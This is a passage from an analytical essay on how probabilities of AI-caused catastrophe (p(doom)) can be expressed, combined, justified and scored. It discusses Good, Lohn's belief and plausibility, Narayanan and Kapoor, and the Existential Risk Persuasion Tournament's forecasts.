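| 1% to 20% | 0.19 | 3.21 | 24.8 |
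| 40% to 59% | 0.19 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 2.31 | 10.1 |

The last column shows why the log odds matter. Fairly weak evidence would move someone from 40% to 59%, but moving from 1% to 20% takes evidence about as strong as four or five sixes in a row from Good's suspect die. A person who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 1%" can sound precise but be much vaguer about the evidence than someone who says "about even".

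A decision depends on where the range lies. A measure that would remove the risk entirely is worth buying whenever the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss. If the cost is 0.5% of the loss, a person with a range of 1% to 20% should buy, because every probability in the range is above 0.5%. If the cost is 5% of the loss, the range doesn't settle the matter. For a measure that removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is ten times as high, so the range wouldn't settle the matter even at a cost of 0.5% of the loss.

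Good observed that in ordinary life people make up their minds, get more evidence or toss a coin, and someone at the 5% threshold has much the same choices. But they can't refuse every option that looks bad somewhere in the range. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, considers how likely it is that the next object out of a bag will be toothpaste, a question for which a range such as 10% to 80% seems natural. Suppose one bet wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't, and another does the reverse. The toothpaste bet looks bad at 10% and the other looks bad at 80%, so a cautious person might refuse both. Yet anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Elga concludes that rational degrees of belief are exact. Good used a single number inside the range when it was convenient, which avoids refusing both bets without treating the number as more than a choice.

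In 2003 Good complained that the ends of an interval are arbitrary. He now preferred to put a bell curve on the log odds, which means assigning probabilities to probabilities.

### Belief and Plausibility

The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together a group of AI "skeptics" and a "concerned" group. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that some such disagreements arise because people use the word "probability" for different questions.

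Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three answers about whether the next roll will show a star:

- Belief is 1/6, because the evidence guarantees one star among the six faces.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are definitely not stars.
- Probability is 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have stars.

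Belief with a capital B therefore measures the strength of the evidence for something, and isn't a degree of belief in Good's sense. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, and Lohn thinks AI risk is uncertain mostly because of ignorance rather than randomness. These ideas come from Glenn Shafer and the statistician Arthur Dempster. They suit evidence such as testimony. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, Belief in his guilt is 80%, but there is no evidence of his innocence.

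Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability from a triplet, he uses the rule

p = C / (C + N)

Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then have a probability of 0.25. The first describes an expert who knows everything relevant, and the second describes one who knows almost nothing, for whom catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997.

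The rule also allows the institute's two groups to have the same Belief. The skeptics could be at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then differ only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility but doubts that it happened. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. This suggests that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. The groups' odds also differ by a factor of 333, which is a large gap to attribute to vocabulary.

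### What the half-seen die leaves open

Lohn's rule leaves out the unseen faces, which is equivalent to assuming that a third of them have stars. Other assumptions are at least as reasonable. Giving each unseen face a probability of one half makes the chance of rolling a star 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 5/12. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to one star in the three seen faces, gives each unseen face a probability of (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 2/5, which makes the chance of a star 11/30. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is in effect a uniform prior of 0.5, but for the die, that fits 5/12 better than the rule's 1/3.

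The rule does worse when there is no evidence against an outcome. If the only face anybody has seen has a star, then C is 1/6, N is 0, and the rule gives a probability of 1, although five faces are still unknown. It would also give a probability of 1 for an expert at [0.15, 0, 0.85], who has a little evidence for catastrophe and otherwise claims not to know.

So the three visible faces alone do not fix a single probability. This is a problem for logical probability, which is supposed to be the one degree of belief that the evidence supports. A defender needs a further principle of reason to pick 1/3, 11/30 or 5/12, or must accept that the evidence supports only a range. Keynes could accept the range, since he held that many logical probabilities have no numerical value. A p(doom) rests on evidence much harder to count than the faces of a die, so anyone who presents an exact figure as what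 the evidence supports should explain the extra assumptions behind it.

### Combining two experts

How an analyst treats ignorance matters even more when they combine opinions. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
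| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules multiply the experts' figures together. If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the product is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is the conflict between the experts. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other weights to total 1, which raises the weight on catastrophe from 0.03 to about 0.042. Logarithmic pooling works more like an average and is meant for experts who have judged the same evidence differently.

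Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. The rule is equivalent here to multiplying the experts' odds, which assumes that both started at even odds and lowered their estimates because of independent evidence. If both had instead started at 5%, and independent evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, their Bayes factors would be about 3.4 and 4.8, and the combined estimate would be 46%. A reader who sees a combined p(doom) should therefore ask where the experts started and whether they relied on the same evidence.

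Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He also grants that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. Good had reservations too, writing that he had not yet understood Shafer's theory and that a critic seemed to have refuted Dempster's approach.

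Lohn's practical advice still holds despite these difficulties. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the catastrophe.

### Whether the number must show how much one knows

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that a probability doesn't need to convey how much knowledge lies behind it. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* he asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, from a coin biased in an unknown direction, and from an unknown process whose two outcomes have been arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. His answer is 50% each time, though we know very different amounts about each, because 50% describes the balance between the outcomes. A philosopher of religion and a teenager can both say "I'm not sure" about God, and anyone can ask them how much thought they have given it. Alexander therefore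 sees no need for "meta-probabilities", and thinks that a probability is the best way to express even a lightly held opinion about AI.

He is right about a single bet on the next toss, where all three coins should get the same odds. But the odds can differ once some tosses have been seen. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. After one head, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin but 68% for the biased one. Someone deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know which coin they have.

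Good might have accepted much of this. He often used exact numbers himself, and he called Keynes's idea of measuring the amount of evidence, whichever way it points, "crummy". He would probably have disagreed about whether the person has an exact number to report, though this is an inference, because he died in 2009 and never saw Alexander's essay. People have an exact number for the coins because nothing favours heads over tails, but no similar symmetry holds between AI destroying the world and AI not destroying it. Alexander defends naming a point "if you land at some specific point", and Good would probably have answered that most people, after honest reflection, arrive at a range.

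## Whether the number can be justified or tested

People who distrust a p(doom) may think that the number has no meaning, that nobody can justify it, or that nobody can check it. These complaints are separate, and one can apply without the others. The claim that there is an 80% chance aliens will land within ten years is meaningful, and anyone can check in ten years whether they landed, but it is unjustified. An astronomer's estimate of the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is meaningful and well justified, but nobody will ever be able to check it.

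### Meaning and "the chance of the thing happening"

Masrani (2020), in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a single event has no objective probability. A coin has one because people can toss it many times and count the heads. The next ten years will happen only once, so there is nothing to count. Masrani doesn't think successful forecasters show otherwise. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but he considers this a fact about the person, not the future. A pub quiz could measure a person's calibration just as well.

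Scott Alexander draws a different conclusion from records of this kind. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he supposes that Samotsvety, a team of contest-winning forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would give nearly the same figure, the figure changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who used it would do better than one who always added five percentage points. Alexander thinks the best name for such a number is "the chance of the thing happening". He says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability", as long as they use it the same way.

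This step moves from one kind of probability to another. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, while "the chance" sounds like the physical probability of one event. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another, who has a barometer, says 60% on 40 of the days and 10% on the other 60. It rains on 24 of the 40 days and six of the 60. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree every day, so calibration alone isn't enough to make either number the physical chance of rain that day. In Good's terms, Samotsvety's 17% is a subjective probability from people with an excellent record. It is also multisubjective if other forecasters agree with it.

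The difference hardly matters for the oil trader, but it matters more when Alexander gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 and asks readers to treat it exactly like the others. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions correctly, and forecasters don't converge on 20% or any other number.

Masrani's pub quiz example also counts against his own view. The answers in a quiz book are already settled, like Good's millionth digit of pi, so no physical chance is involved. Yet a contestant who is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure should still accept an even-money bet on one of those answers. A number can therefore be worth acting on without matching any physical chance.

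He is more convincing when he complains that people offer numbers in place of arguments. If one expert can cite a one-in-two chance of advanced AI this century because experts believe it, another can answer with 0.00001%, and nobody learns anything from the exchange. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg quote the forecaster Michael Story, who says that someone facing a disease outbreak wants to know how the virus spreads and how to stop it, as well as the likely number of cases. Good would not have objected. One of his principles of rationality in *Good Thinking* is that people should state which judgments they have used and which parts of their argument depend on them.

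### What could justify it

The best-known attack on the justification for these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic only through induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a frequency. Car insurers use the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is ever uniquely correct and that an event's uniqueness is a matter of degree. Good similarly held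 that every event is unique in some way, and remarked that actuaries usually select a reference class that favours their own company. Induction is meant to estimate a physical probability, but choosing the class takes subjective judgment.

Deduction can produce an exact probability if the theory is good enough. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. This is a tautological probability within Holmes's model of the case, so it is only as reliable as the model.

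Estimates of asteroid risk combine the two methods. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict how much computing power a human-level system needs, on the assumption that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids and point out that the calculation doesn't address loss of control at all.

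That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". This is a fair description of many psychological probabilities. Good's subjective probabilities have at least been checked for consistency in his black box, but one person with a p(doom) of 0.01% and another with 50% could both pass every such check. Narayanan and Kapoor want a figure that a government could defend to citizens who doubt it. That requires either a logical probability, which everyone must accept given the evidence, or at least a multisubjective one.

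Their reason is political. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it, and they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities.

But a government also relies on a judgment of the risk when it leaves AI alone. As Good put it, "Every decision is a bet." A government that weighs costs against benefits but won't spend 0.5% of the potential loss to remove the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's standard justifies that figure no better than it justifies 5%. They also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and a reader objected beneath the essay that they can't be confident of this if forecasts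 are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a principle of government, which someone could reject without making a mistake about probability. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that numbers are useful even where no reference class exists, because they show how opinion moves. The site's users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022, while commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on February 24. The example supports forecasting wars, but it doesn't do much to support estimates of extinction risk, because the world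 has seen many invasions and this question had an answer within three months.

Her other example is an imaginary person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "rather more worried" instead of giving numbers.

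### Four months of argument

Even if the evidence doesn't determine a number, people might still come to agree on one by debating it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, where they read each other's reasons, argued and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for good written reasoning. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

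| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as good Bayesians would. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, since no result would prove them wrong for decades.

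A better-run discussion might have changed people's estimates more. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a response. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. As things stand, neither 3% nor 0.38% is a multisubjective probability.

The long-range forecasts can't be checked until 2100, so the organisers scored each person on how well they predicted other participants' answers, which someone can do well even if those answers are all wrong. The best-scoring fifth gave lower risks of extinction, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts (only five people). But Hadshar explains that the superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often talk to one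 another.

Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

Forecasters can normally answer such doubts with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once people know the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who said 30% every day averages 0.21, and the one with the barometer averages 0.15, which is better even though both are calibrated. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Confident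 mistakes score very badly, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets minus infinity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither rule can be used in practice to detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. If one person says 1%, another says one in a million, and nothing happens, the first does worse by only 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. They then imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

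The calculation is in a footnote, and it depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their totals is then the luck of which questions each of them got. Using a normal approximation, the number of forecasts needed is about

2.7 × variance of the difference in score ÷ (average advantage of F)²

F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.000025 per forecast. If F and G answer different questions, the variance is 0.5, and detecting that advantage takes about two billion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor dropped the constants, so their figure is too low for the case they describe. If F and G answer the same questions, they tie exactly on 99% of them, which cancels the effect of luck on those questions and reduces the variance to about 0.000025.

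| Forecasts needed | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, only those with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

An examiner could detect G's error by asking only about rare events. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough, which is a lot of work but possible. About five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

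G also exaggerates only mildly, since G's 1% is usually no more than a few times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million, which is much easier to detect. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if someone gave 1% to each of 300 such events and none happened, that would be good evidence of exaggeration. For someone who says 10%, 29 events would be enough.

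Nobody has 300 events comparable to extinction from AI. They would have to be something like 300 inventions, each rated as having a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the ratings were correct, a civilisation that tried all 300 would have a 5% chance of surviving. The lack of a reference class is therefore the stronger objection. A few hundred forecasts of comparable events would be enough to reveal a gross exaggeration, but no number of forecasts about elections or wars shows how well someone judges the risk of extinction from AI.

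Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic rule inflates estimates, because its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens makes it rational to report the higher end of one's range. They correct this in another footnote, where they explain that the best report is the mean, which is also the figure to use in making decisions, so the rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate.

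### Records on shorter questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the forecasts on them could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

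A single misjudgment, that AI would improve slowly, could explain all four of the superforecasters' misses, so multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities, which gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, may count the same error four times. The experts had failures too. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when they had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

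Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates, but only by a limited amount. In a survey after the tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% among the superforecasters who responded. It rose to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that AGI exists by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. So even superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would have a median below the experts' initial 2%. Most of the disagreement is about what such a system would do, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on that.

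Short-range forecasts of AI have since been more accurate, at least for one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 points too low on a fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. AI systems have also come close to the accuracy of the best human forecasters and are improving rapidly, according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, which discusses whether the limited predictability of the world will soon stop that improvement.

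These results show that people and machines can learn to forecast events a few months away, in areas where frequent outcomes reveal their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A forecaster could be excellent on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95% and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a probability near 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor support using forecasts of AI milestones in policy if the milestone is meaningful. They accepted Metaculus's 96% forecast for human-machine parity before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams.

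### Good's own forecast

Good made two forecasts that can now be checked. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In a 1977 essay on computer chess, he also gave a probability above one half that a machine would be able to simulate all the intellectual activities of any man by the end of the century. Neither machine existed when the century ended.

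How much this counts against him depends on the number he had in mind. If he meant 60%, he gave failure a 40% chance, while a sceptic who said 5% gave it 95%. The Bayes factor is then 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, in the sceptic's favour, which is only slightly stronger evidence than a single six from Good's suspect die. If he meant 95%, the factor is 19. The second forecast adds almost nothing, because both failed for the same reason: the machine had not been built.

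A p(doom) is even harder to grade. If humanity is alive in 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. This is just over a tenth of a deciban, which is far too little evidence for anyone to notice.
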